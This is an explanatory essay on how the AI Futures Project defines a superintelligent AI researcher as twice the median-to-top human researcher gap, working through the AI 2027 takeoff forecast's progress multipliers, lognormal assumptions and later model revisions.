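# Defining a superintelligent AI researcher by the gap between median and top human researchers

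## Why forecasters define a research AI above the best human

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is a hypothetical AI system that is far better at AI research than any human. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, uses the term for a late stage of a process in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The group measures "far better" by the skill gap between the median and top researchers at a leading AI company. A SIAR exceeds the top researcher by twice that gap.

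The forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) wrote the definition in *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. Their group, AI Futures (2025), kept the idea, with changes, in the forecasting model it presented that December.

### What AI researchers do

Companies improve their AI models largely by trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, codes it, trains a model with it and checks whether the model is better. According to *When Decades Become Days*, an analysis of AI 2027 on the blog Second Thoughts, ideas are plentiful, but nobody can judge in advance which will work, and every trial uses scarce computing power.

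Kokotajlo and Lifland picture a typical month in which one large training run uses most of a company's chips and teams share the rest. Each team does about one small run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work move on to larger tests and eventually into the main run.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Selection means thinking up experiments, deciding which to run and working out what the results imply. Skill at selection is called research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementation sooner, because there is plenty of code to train on and a computer can check whether it works, whereas good judgement about experiments is much harder to score.

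The division matters because the two skills have different limits. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI that made the coding part of research about 100 times faster would make research as a whole only about 5 times faster, since people would still wait for experiments to finish and argue about what to try next. They multiplied guessed speedups of 1.5 to 3 times from lending all the chips to one team at a time, 1.2 to 2 from smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 from fewer wasted runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 from more elaborate experiments, with a small deduction because identical AIs share the same blind spots. The result was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5 and described as just a guess.

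Better research taste gets around part of this limit. An AI that picks experiments ten times as informative learns ten times as much from the same chips, however long each run takes. Much of the forecast therefore depends on how far an AI's taste could exceed the best human's.

### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

When AI helps improve AI, the speed of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. A forecaster therefore has to state how capable the AI is at each stage and how much it speeds up the next stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland express the speed-up as a progress multiplier. If a company with AI help improves its software as much in one week as it would have in five weeks without that help, the multiplier is 5. Software here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI, and the comparison holds the supply of chips nearly fixed.

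They then set four milestones along the route. For each one, they give median guesses of the multiplier that an AI at that level would provide and of how many years human researchers alone would need to get from that milestone to the next.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | It does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder, much faster and in many copies. | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of zero) |
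| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | It does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, much faster and in many copies. | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | It is vastly better than the best human researcher at AI research. | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | It is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. | 2,000 | – |

Forecasters estimate when a milestone will arrive by combining the time humans alone would need to reach it with how much AI multiplies research speed. Humans alone would need about 4 years to get from SC to SAR. A constant multiplier of 5 would shorten that to roughly ten months, and a multiplier of 25 to two months. The real multiplier would rise from 5 to 25 along the way, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation of that rise gave a median of 0.3 years. The same method extends the forecast to ASI, but only if each milestone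 is precisely defined, because a forecaster cannot estimate the years of work between two levels without knowing how far apart they are.

For the same reason, AI Futures largely replaced the popular term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which people define differently, with narrower terms. The December model starts from an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It keeps SAR, SIAR and ASI, and adds a level for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A fixed milestone also lets outsiders see when a forecaster has changed his mind. Three months after publishing the model, AI Futures reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automated coder forward from late 2029.

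People still dispute whether current systems reach even much lower levels. In November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Because the tasks came from one institute, the result is only a loose guide to how the models would perform inside an AI company.

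### Older definitions without a size

The idea of a machine far above human ability is much older than these forecasts. The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires only that the machine be better at designing machines than its designers are, and he did not specify by how much.

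In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Because he did not specify how much smarter, he had no numerical target for superintelligence, as he did for hardware. He estimated the brain's computing capacity at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, assumed that computer speed doubles every 12 to 18 months, and calculated that the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. A 2005 postscript recorded that a machine had passed the lower figure. He also outlined a case for superintelligence arriving within the first third of the 21st century, but he gave no number for the last step, writing only that it would become feasible "not long" after human-level AI. In a 2008 postscript,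 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

He could be more exact about one special case, "weak superintelligence", a mind with human abilities that runs faster. Intelligence had no unit of measurement, but speed does, so each doubling of processor speed makes such a mind faster by a known amount.

The gap also affected surveys of experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote a later definition of Bostrom's, on which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In 2012 and 2013 they asked AI researchers and others to suppose that a machine could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to "greatly surpass" every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years after that. The median answers were 10% for 2 years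 and 75% for 30 years. The 30-year medians of the four groups of respondents ranged from 50% to 90%. Some of that spread surely reflects different views about the speed of progress, but some may come from different ideas of how much "greatly" is, and the answers don't show how much comes from each. One expert had trouble even with the lower threshold, and wrote back that he or she could not say what a "typical human" is.

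Being "much better than a genius" may also not be possible in every field. Computers far outplay chess grandmasters, but Second Thoughts notes an argument that the best people may already be near the limit on messier tasks, such as forecasting or persuasion. Neither side can say what would settle this without defining how much better counts as "much better".

### Units for measuring skill

An AI can be measured against human researchers by where it would fall in a ranking of them. Suppose a company ranks its researchers by the value of their labour, meaning how much their thinking contributes to research, leaving aside delays due to scarce computing power. The median researcher is in the middle of the ranking. Percentiles describe the other positions, so a researcher at the 84th percentile does better than 84% of their colleagues.

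Skill may be spread around the median in different ways. Heights roughly follow a bell-shaped curve, with most people near the middle and few at either end. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of distance from the middle of such a curve. On any such curve, one SD above the middle is about the 84th percentile, and two SDs is about the 98th. For heights, each SD adds the same number of centimetres.

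Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the value of researchers' labour follows a lognormal distribution. Here the logarithm of the value is bell-shaped, so each SD multiplies the value by the same factor. If the factor in the invented company is 2, the upper half of its ranking looks like this:

| SDs above the median | Percentile | Value of labour (median = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 1 |
| 1 | 84th | 2 |
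| 2 | 97.7th | 4 |
| 3 | 99.9th | 8 |

Suppose the best researcher is worth 8 median colleagues, as in the bottom row of the table. On an ordinary scale, the best is 7 units above the median, so an AI that is as far above the best would be worth 15 median researchers. On a log scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications, the gap is a factor of 8, so the AI would be worth 64. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the log scale because they think it fits the spread of researchers' abilities better.

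The forecasters admit that the lognormal curve is a simplification. Companies turn away weak applicants, and salaries suggest that the lowest-ranked researcher is much closer to the median than the highest-ranked one is. They left this out for lack of time. The omission matters less because they measure only from the median upwards.

The December model also relies on effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose a company trains one model with 100 units of computation and the next with 300, and better algorithms now do with one unit what used to take four. Training compute has tripled and software efficiency has quadrupled, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. Forecasters usually count such growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so twelvefold growth is a little over one OOM. Some rival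 forecasts measure distance mainly in OOMs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for example, includes an estimate that training efficiency could improve by about 4 OOMs, or ten thousand times, before it matched the efficiency of human learning.

The software part of effective compute is hard to observe. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, and much of the apparent improvement in algorithms may come from better data.

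### From a distance to a date

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a log scale to convert "vastly better" into a number of years. They assume that each doubling of cumulative human research effort multiplies the value of an AI's labour by a fixed factor, so equal distances on the log scale require equal numbers of doublings.

The forecasters suppose that it takes 10 years of human research effort to reach an AI as good as the median researcher, and 5 more to reach one as good as the best, so total effort grows by a factor of 1.5. The gap between the best researcher and the SIAR is twice the gap between the median and the best, so total effort must grow by 1.5 twice more, a factor of 2.25. That takes it from 15 years to just under 34, and the difference is the 19 human-only years in the table of milestones. With the multiplier rising from 25 to 250 on the way, their simulation shortens those 19 years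 to a median of 0.3.

The result is very sensitive to the guess of 5 years for the step from median to best. If that step took 10 years, the step to SIAR would take 60. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 1 to 25 years for the first step, which implies a range from about 2 years to nearly 400 for the second. After accounting for the speed-up from AI, their 80% range for the time from SAR to SIAR is about two weeks to 56 years.

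## How the definition works in its two versions

Both versions of the definition test how good an AI's research is and how much of that research the company can run. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured quality by the value of the AI's labour, and required a fixed speed and number of copies. In December, AI Futures measured quality by how rare the same ability would be among human researchers, and replaced the speed and copy requirements with a cap on computing power.

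### The April 2025 version

The April quality test compares three AIs. One does research as well as the median researcher at a leading AI company, the SAR matches the top researcher, and the SIAR is better than both. Kokotajlo and Lifland require the gap between the SAR and the SIAR to be twice the gap between the median-level AI and the SAR.

Distance here is measured in the value of labour, so it covers all the thinking that research involves but not delays caused by scarce computing power. The log scale makes the target more demanding because it doesn't limit how many top researchers the AI must be worth. On an ordinary scale, an AI two gaps above the top researcher would always be worth less than three top researchers, however large the gap.

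Besides meeting the quality requirement, a SIAR must finish research tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best researcher. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Speed here means the rate of finished work, so an AI that wrote 30 times as fast as a person but needed three attempts at everything would be only 10 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland again leave out time spent waiting for experiments. The AI must also be broad enough to do as well, on average, when compared with other top researchers who have different specialities.

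Thirty times as many copies working at 30 times the speed are equivalent to 900 top researchers for every human on the staff. As an example, Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that in 2027 OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in AI 2027, would own computing power equal to 10 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. They estimated that 5% of it could run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, which they counted as 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed. At 30 agents per human, that implies a human research staff of about 1,700.

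The 30-fold requirement is measured against a 2025 projection of how many researchers a company would employ if AI automated none of the work. If it were measured against actual headcount, a company could reach the milestone sooner by laying people off.

The SAR has to meet the same speed and copy requirements, so only skill separates it from the SIAR.

### Two readings of "twice the gap"

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain "twice" in a single sentence that can be read as setting either of two different requirements. They first put the SIAR's lead over the top researcher at "2 doublings more" than the top researcher's lead over the median, then restate this in brackets as a difference "2x greater in log space".

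If a top researcher is worth 8 median researchers, the gap between them is three doublings. One version of the definition makes the SIAR's gap above the top researcher two doublings larger than that, so the SIAR is worth 32 top researchers, while the other makes the gap twice as many doublings, so it is worth 64.

In general, let R be the value of the top researcher's labour divided by the median researcher's. If the definition requires two extra doublings, the SIAR must be worth 4R top researchers. If it requires twice the distance, the SIAR must be worth R² top researchers. The two formulas agree only when R is 4. The figures below are calculated from these formulas.

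| Top researcher's value (median = 1) | SIAR's value in top researchers, two extra doublings | SIAR's value in top researchers, twice the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3.25 | 13 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6.25 | 25 | 39 |
| 10 | 40 | 100 |

The formulas differ most in a company where everyone is about equally good. R is then close to 1, so there is hardly any gap to double, and "twice the distance" would make an AI a SIAR almost as soon as it matched the top researcher. Two extra doublings would still require an AI about four times as good as that researcher. Twice the distance is the harder target at a company where a few researchers are far better than everyone else.

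Kokotajlo and Lifland's own calculations use twice the distance. To estimate how much a SIAR would speed up research, they took R to be 3.25, based on a small survey of researchers, and squared it. They rounded the result to 10 and multiplied it by the SAR's progress multiplier of 25 to get 250 for the SIAR. Their estimate of 19 human-only years from SAR to SIAR also doubles the distance.

Two extra doublings would have changed these forecasts only a little. The multiplier would work out to 325, and the human-only time to about 21 years if R is 3.25. The choice of R matters more. The same survey gave 6.25 for research skill as a whole, including engineering, and 3.25 for research taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred the smaller number because they expect taste to limit progress once AI does the engineering. Squaring 6.25 instead would have given a multiplier of nearly 1,000. The definition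 covers skill at all the thinking that research involves, so the larger number arguably fits its wording better.

The authors don't explain why both phrasings appear. One possible reason is that they had guessed a ratio of 4 before they saw the survey answers, and at that ratio the phrasings mean the same thing.

### The December 2025 version

Ranking an AI against a company's researchers measures the AI's ability only until it passes the best of them. After that, a slightly better AI and a vastly better one both rank first.

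AI Futures gets around this with a thought experiment. It treats the company's researchers as a sample from whatever process produced them, and imagines drawing from that process without end, for example on parallel Earths. Somewhere in that endless supply are people far better than anyone the company employs, so an AI that beats the company's best still has a position in the ranking. The definition then works in four steps:

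1. Find the AI's percentile in the imaginary population.
2. Convert the percentile into SDs above the median, using a standard bell curve.
3. Find the top researcher's position in the same way. The median researcher is at zero.
4. Check whether the AI is twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median.

AI Futures writes the last step as a formula, in which s stands for a position in SDs:

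s(SIAR) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median))

Since s(median) is zero, the SIAR is three times as many SDs above the median as the top researcher. If the top researcher were at +2 SDs, the SIAR would be at +6.

Step 2 relabels percentiles as SDs. Any ranking has percentiles, so this works whether or not research skill follows a bell curve. If everyone's skill doubled, or the top tenth became a hundred times better while keeping their order, each person's SD figure would stay the same.

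The December version also drops the requirement for 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies. AI Futures instead limits how much computing power the AI may use. A SAR gets 1% of the company's computing power for research taste, and with that it must choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff whose members all match the top researcher. It must also be able to do all the company's coding with no more than 5%. Coding gets the larger share because companies now spend more human labour on it than on choosing experiments. A SIAR has the same limits.

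The December definition is easier to meet, because an AI with superb judgement that is too expensive to run in huge numbers now qualifies if it can do the job within the budget. AI Futures describes its new SAR as the old one without the 30-fold speed and numbers, and with research taste separated from coding. The April and December dates for a SAR or SIAR therefore refer to different milestones and can't be compared directly.

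### Working the numbers

The formula requires a position for the top researcher, and converting the result to a level of research taste also requires the ratio of top to median taste. The December model reportedly places the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best of a thousand, which is about 3.1 SDs above the median. The usual ratio is 3.7, so one experiment chosen by the top researcher is worth 3.7 chosen by the median one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) confirm in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that 3.7 was Lifland's median estimate up to August 2026.

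If taste is lognormal, each SD multiplies it by about 1.5, and the rest is arithmetic.

| Position | SDs above the median | How rare among researchers | Taste (median = 1) | Taste (top = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Top researcher | 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | 1 |
| One gap above the top | 6.2 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| SIAR | 9.3 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^20 | 51 | 13.7 |

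A SIAR would learn as much from one experiment as the top researcher learns from about 14 and the median researcher from about 51. If the company had 1,000 researchers, finding a human employee that good would require searching about 1.4 × 10^17 parallel Earths.

The taste figures are probably a little high for the model itself, because AI Futures assumes progress flattens as AI nears the limits of intelligence. How soon it starts to flatten depends on where those limits are.

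Only the SD and rarity columns depend on the reported 99.9th percentile. If the top researcher were at the 99th percentile instead, 2.3 SDs above the median, the SIAR would be at 7 SDs, and people as good would be about a hundred million times more common. Its taste would still be 51 times the median researcher's. The top-to-median ratio of 3.7 would be spread over fewer SDs, so each SD would multiply taste by more. On a lognormal curve, the SIAR's taste relative to the median is always the cube of that ratio, whatever the top researcher's percentile.

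### Worth and rarity

The April version measures the value of the AI's labour by how many top researchers it would replace. The December version measures the AI's rarity by how many researchers one would have to draw before finding a human equal.

The two versions give the same answer if the curve is lognormal. Each gap in SDs then multiplies value by R, so going up two more gaps gives R² times the top researcher's value, as in the April calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a lognormal curve in April, and the December model reportedly uses one for research taste.

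The April and December definitions set different thresholds if the value of taste doesn't follow a lognormal curve. Suppose it followed a bell curve instead, so that each SD added a fixed amount rather than multiplying, with the top researcher still 3.1 SDs above the median and worth 3.7 times as much. Each 3.1-SD gap would then add the value of 2.7 median researchers, and an AI at 9.3 SDs would be worth 9.1 median researchers, or about 2.5 top ones. The April definition would still require an AI worth 51 median researchers, so an AI worth 10 would count as a SIAR under the December definition but fall far short under the April one. If the best researchers are further ahead of their colleagues than a lognormal curve allows, the December threshold is the higher one.

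Kokotajlo and Lifland's own intuitions in April don't fit a lognormal curve well. They speculated that one person among a thousand or a million Earths would have perhaps 10 times the research taste of today's best human, and they said this corresponds loosely to a SIAR. If each extra Earth is treated as another copy of a company with 1,000 researchers, a lognormal curve with the ratio of 3.7 predicts that the best person from a million copies would have about 3.4 times the top researcher's taste. By the same arithmetic, finding someone 10 times as good would take more than 100 trillion copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland called their idea highly speculative, and they may have been thinking of the whole population instead of one company's staff. Even so, matching the best person from a million Earths and being 10 times as good as today's best human could be very different targets.

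The difference also affects how anyone could check whether an AI had become a SIAR. Worth is at least partly measurable. For example, one could give an AI and several researchers the same chips and compare how much each learned. Rarity across parallel Earths can't be measured directly, so a forecaster using the December definition has to measure worth first, then convert it into rarity with an assumed curve. That curve has to hold out to 9.3 SDs, but a company of 1,000 people provides evidence only up to about 3.

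### The same factor of two in superintelligence

Both versions use the factor of two again for ASI, the milestone after SIAR. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland defined an ASI as an AI whose lead over the best human professional at "every cognitive task" is twice that professional's lead over the median one. They also described it as roughly a SAR for every cognitive task, but this understates the definition, since a SAR only matches the best human. In December, AI Futures kept the factor of two but changed "every" task to "virtually all".

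The December version adds a practical test. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, an ASI could automate 95% of the jobs that Americans can do remotely, at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. The milestone just below ASI requires the AI to automate the same 95% of jobs, without having to outperform the best human.

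The two milestones differ most in who counts as the median. For a SIAR, it is the median researcher at one company. For an ASI, the April version used the median professional across a whole field. In December, AI Futures replaced this with the median of a hypothetical group, everyone who has taken the SAT (the American college entrance exam), if they had all trained professionally for the task in question. It did so because real professions differ in size and competence. A job that requires years of exams has a strong median worker, so its best worker is not very far ahead. In a job that almost anyone can get, the gap may be much larger, and an AI would then have to be much better to be two such gaps ahead of the best worker.

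The SIAR definition has no such correction, so its target depends on how the company hires. Suppose one company's median researcher is worth 1 and its top researcher 4. The ratio is 4, and a SIAR must be worth 4 × 4² = 64. A rival hires only stronger candidates, so its median researcher is worth 2, while its top researcher is also worth 4. Its ratio is 2, and a SIAR must be worth only 4 × 2² = 16. The same AI, worth 20, would be a SIAR at the rival but not at the first company.

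The gap between median and top researchers is considerably larger across a whole field than within one company. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the median researcher at a frontier company has at least 3 times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. If the best researcher in the field works at such a company and has 3.25 times its median researcher's taste, the field-wide ratio is between about 10 and 33. Squaring that ratio gives an ASI target for research taste of roughly 95 to 1,050 times the best human's, compared with about 11 times for a SIAR (calculated from these figures).

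The low end agrees with their own estimate. They thought moving to the field-wide comparison would take a bit less than another step the size of the one from SAR to SIAR, and a full second step would give 10.6 × 10.6, or about 112. They added another half step for doing every cognitive task, not just AI research. They expected that part to be easier because an AI that is extremely good at AI research should pick up many other skills with little extra work.

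### Changes since December 2025

The forecasters updated the model twice in 2026 without changing the two-gap rule. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier and adjusted a few of Kokotajlo's estimates for the later stages, which made his forecast slightly faster.

AI Futures also reworded the coding milestone that a SIAR has to meet. In December, it described an automated coder as an AI that is as productive on its own as the company's human coders would be without AI. By April, it described the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The requirement is much the same, because both descriptions compare a company with only AI coders to one with only human coders.

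The August update changed more of the calculation. The forecasters began to simulate the time a company needs to train a new model before it can use its own software improvements, which made very fast progress less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of the ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4, citing research that was not yet public. Kokotajlo's estimate was already about 4, and Halstead's was 4.35. The AI Futures Project's list of posts includes no later model update as of its latest entry, dated 2 October 2026.

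The higher ratios raise the target even though the rule is the same. At a ratio of 4, a SIAR has 64 times the median researcher's taste and 16 times the top researcher's. At Halstead's ratio of 4.35, it has about 82 times the median researcher's taste and 19 times the top researcher's.

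## Why its authors chose the human gap and why they doubled it

The definition uses twice the gap between a company's median and top researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland give several reasons for using this gap but almost none for doubling it. The closest thing to a reason for doubling comes from a passage on another question.

### A distance that people have seen

Many people have worked with both ordinary and excellent researchers, but nobody has worked with one far better than the best human, so nobody can say from experience what such a researcher would be worth. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that people at AI companies have at least "some amount of intuition" about how much research taste varies between the median and the best researcher. He and Kokotajlo could therefore ask them, and their small survey produced the figure of 3.25.

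The April forecast also needed an estimate of how many years humans alone would take to get from one milestone to the next. Lifland told AXRP that this was the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask about it. A respondent would have to picture a company that has built a superhuman AI, is not allowed to use it for research, and spends years improving it by hand. Kokotajlo supplied the first guesses, and Lifland roughly extended them to the later milestones. It is much easier to estimate how much better the best colleague is than the median one.

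The human range is also useful because AIs have already crossed it in other fields. The December model requires an estimate of how fast an AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Lifland said that nobody seems to have studied this, at least publicly, so AI Futures looked at how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various other measures and assumed that taste would improve at a similar pace. Lifland described both this estimate and the survey's estimate of the width of the human range in taste as very uncertain. The estimate of pace is a bold guess, since judgement about experiments may improve much more slowly than skills that a computer can score.

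### Why they track research taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose to measure the distance in research taste, rather than in other skills or computing power, because they expect taste to drive any very fast takeoff.

Coding alone can't do so. Lifland recalled that in the newer model, even unlimited coding labour would make software progress only about 15 times faster. Better taste gets around the shortage of chips, at least until taste reaches its own limit, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is far off. They guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence would choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best humans.

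Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree with Tom Davidson, who has published several models of AI takeoff, about how to measure progress in algorithms. Davidson mainly asks how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old AI, for example how much less 2025 algorithms need than 2015 ones to match a 2015 system. Kokotajlo and Lifland would rather ask how much more computing power the 2015 algorithms would need to match a 2025 system. The answer could be far larger, and perhaps no amount would be enough. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for gains that his measure misses, but they think that is too little.

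They disagree about r, the number of times the value of an AI's labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, progress speeds up once AI does all the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median r was 4, while Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2.

Their r of 4 comes from the human gap. Going from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's raises total effort from 10 years of human research to 15, or about 0.6 of a doubling. Based on their survey, they put the gain at a factor of about 5, or 2.3 doublings, and 2.3 divided by 0.6 is about 4. With 3.25, their figure for taste alone, r would have been about 3. An r derived from the human gap can therefore be no more reliable than the survey and the guess of 5 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that gains in capability are harder to measure than gains in efficiency, and they offer their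 method as a complement to models fitted to past data, whose main attraction is that they use measured trends in effective compute.

A reader of the AI Futures Project blog also objected to the choice of taste, doubting that it is a general ability. The reader saw taste as a set of hunches about which experiments will be informative, which people learn by watching many experiments, directly or through colleagues and textbooks, and which become outdated as research moves on to new kinds of models and data. If the reader is right, an AI can't develop extraordinary taste faster than it can see results, and scarce computing power limits how many results there are. The gap would still describe how much better today's best researchers are than their colleagues, but it would be a poorer guide to how easily an AI could gain the same advantage again at a higher level.

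### One answer, used several times

The human gap is convenient mainly because the same number can be used more than once. If skill is lognormal, a survey answer about the distance from median to top also applies to the next stretch of the same length above the top. Kokotajlo and Lifland use their survey answers at nearly every stage of the April forecast after the superhuman coder.

Their progress multiplier of 25 for the SAR already includes one of these answers. They estimated the multiplier in three ways. First, they multiplied their guesses about each way SARs would help and got 417, which they thought was too high.

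The second method starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast. The company has no more chips than before, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers with a tenth of their usual computing power would work at about 40% of their usual speed, and they extended this to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is roughly 7, which they multiplied by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 because every researcher would be as good as the best. After deducting for blind spots that identical AIs would share, they got 26.

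The factor of 2.5 comes from their survey. The median respondent thought a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely with its median researchers. A real company has a mixture, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed its speed was already halfway between the two on a log scale and took the square root of 6.25.

The third method uses an earlier survey, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working at 30 times human speed. The respondents thought AI progress would be between 1.5 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all AI progress, and about half of that comes from more training compute. They then multiplied by 2.5 again and got 24.

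They were surprised that the second and third methods agreed so closely, but the agreement isn't evidence that the human gap is right, because both methods use the same 2.5. If that survey answer was too high, both results are too high.

The survey's figure for taste alone is 3.25. Squaring it to cover two gaps and rounding to 10 gives the factor that raises the SAR's 25 to the SIAR's 250. The 19 years of human research between the two milestones are based on the same two gaps, each counted as 0.6 of a doubling.

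They also used the distance from SAR to SIAR as a unit for placing the next milestone, ASI, which they put about 1.25 of these steps beyond SIAR. At a factor of 10 per step, that would have raised the progress multiplier about 18-fold. They lowered the increase to 8-fold because they expected diminishing returns, which took the multiplier from 250 at SIAR to 2,000 at ASI.

This saves a forecaster from guessing separately about each stage, but any mistake carries into later stages. If the top researcher's taste were worth only 2 median researchers, the SIAR's multiplier would be 100, and if it were worth 5, the multiplier would be 625. The error would then carry over to ASI.

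### Where the factor of two comes from

In the April forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland state the factor of two without defending it. The closest they come is a reply to an imagined critic who asks why the progress multiplier wouldn't level off below 1,000 or 10,000. They answer that the distribution of human research taste has a long upper tail and shows no sign of approaching a limit.

To guess the limit of human research ability, they borrow Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for estimating how much of something is still to come from how much there has been so far. The Great Pyramid has stood for thousands of years, so it will probably stand for thousands more. By analogy, they suggest that the best possible human researcher may be about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their more normal peers.

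As part of this argument, they remark that 1,000 or a million Earths might contain someone with 10 times the taste of today's best human, which is roughly a SIAR. A much larger population would reveal some of the unused range. They call the reasoning hand-wavy and are confident only that the limit probably isn't exactly at the best person measured so far.

This argument for doubling the gap seems to justify only one gap above the top researcher. If the limit for humans is as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median, a researcher at that limit would be worth 3.25 top ones. A researcher worth 10 top ones is two gaps above the top researcher.

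The two figures can be reconciled if "more normal peers" means researchers in the field as a whole. At the low end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess, a leading company's median researcher has 3 times the taste of the worldwide median, and its top researcher has about 10 times. The gap between the worldwide median and that top researcher is then about two of the gaps within the company, so going up by the same distance again would lead to the SIAR. They don't spell this out, and it works only at the low end of their guess. At the high end, where the company's median researcher has 10 times the worldwide median's taste, the limit would be more than 30 times the top researcher's ability.

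Lindy's law is also easier to justify for time than for skill. Someone who finds a pile of leaves at a random moment is as likely to see it in the first half of its existence as in the second, so its age is a fair guess at how long it has left. There is no similar reason to think that today's best researcher is at a random point on a scale that runs up to the human limit. AI Futures used the law again in December to argue for modesty about trends, saying that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has and that nobody should confidently extend the current one for thirty years. The same caution, applied to the gap within a company, would allow one more gap above the best human but make a second harder to justify.

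The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, makes a related argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. If nature limited runners to 15 miles per hour, he argues, many good athletes would be bunched together at that speed. Instead, Usain Bolt stands out from everyone else, which suggests that the top recorded speed depends on how many people there are to choose from. The same goes for the most charismatic politicians, so Alexander thinks it would be "a crazy coincidence" if the limit of charisma were exactly at their level.

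This is a better argument than Lindy's law for expecting some room above the best human, because it depends on whether the best people are bunched together, which we can observe. It doesn't show how much room there is. A million more Earths would surely produce someone faster than Bolt, but presumably not someone ten times as fast.

An AI need not stop at the human limit, wherever that is. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that AI developers can change things that people can't change about themselves, such as the size of the brain and the way it learns. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can no longer stand, and then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. They guess that the advantage at the limits of intelligence is 1,000-fold, which is almost six gaps above the top researcher if each gap is worth 3.25. The SIAR, at two gaps, would be only a third of the way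 there. Their guess makes two gaps look attainable, but it does the same for one, three or four.

Lifland restated the factor of two for superintelligence in his interview with AXRP but didn't give a reason there either. The discussion under the December post on the AI Futures Project blog doesn't seem to contain an explanation. It is mostly about dates and how to extend the trend in the length of tasks that AIs can do.

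Two gaps may have been a convenient way to quantify "vastly better." An AI one gap above the top researcher would exceed that researcher by about as much as the researcher exceeds ordinary colleagues, which is an impressive but familiar difference. An AI two gaps above would be worth about ten top researchers, which most people would probably call vastly better. This is only a guess, and the same reasoning would justify three gaps just as well.

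### One, two or three gaps

The table recalculates the April forecast with other multiples. The top researcher's taste is worth 3.25 median researchers throughout. As in the original, total research effort grows from 10 years to 15 between median and top. The last column assumes the progress multiplier rises exponentially from the SAR's 25 as the work gets done.

| Multiple | AI's taste (top researcher = 1) | Progress multiplier | Human-only years after SAR | Actual time after SAR |
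|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 81 | 7.5 | 2 months |
| 2 | 10.6 | 264 | 19 | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 34 | 858 | 36 | 5 months |

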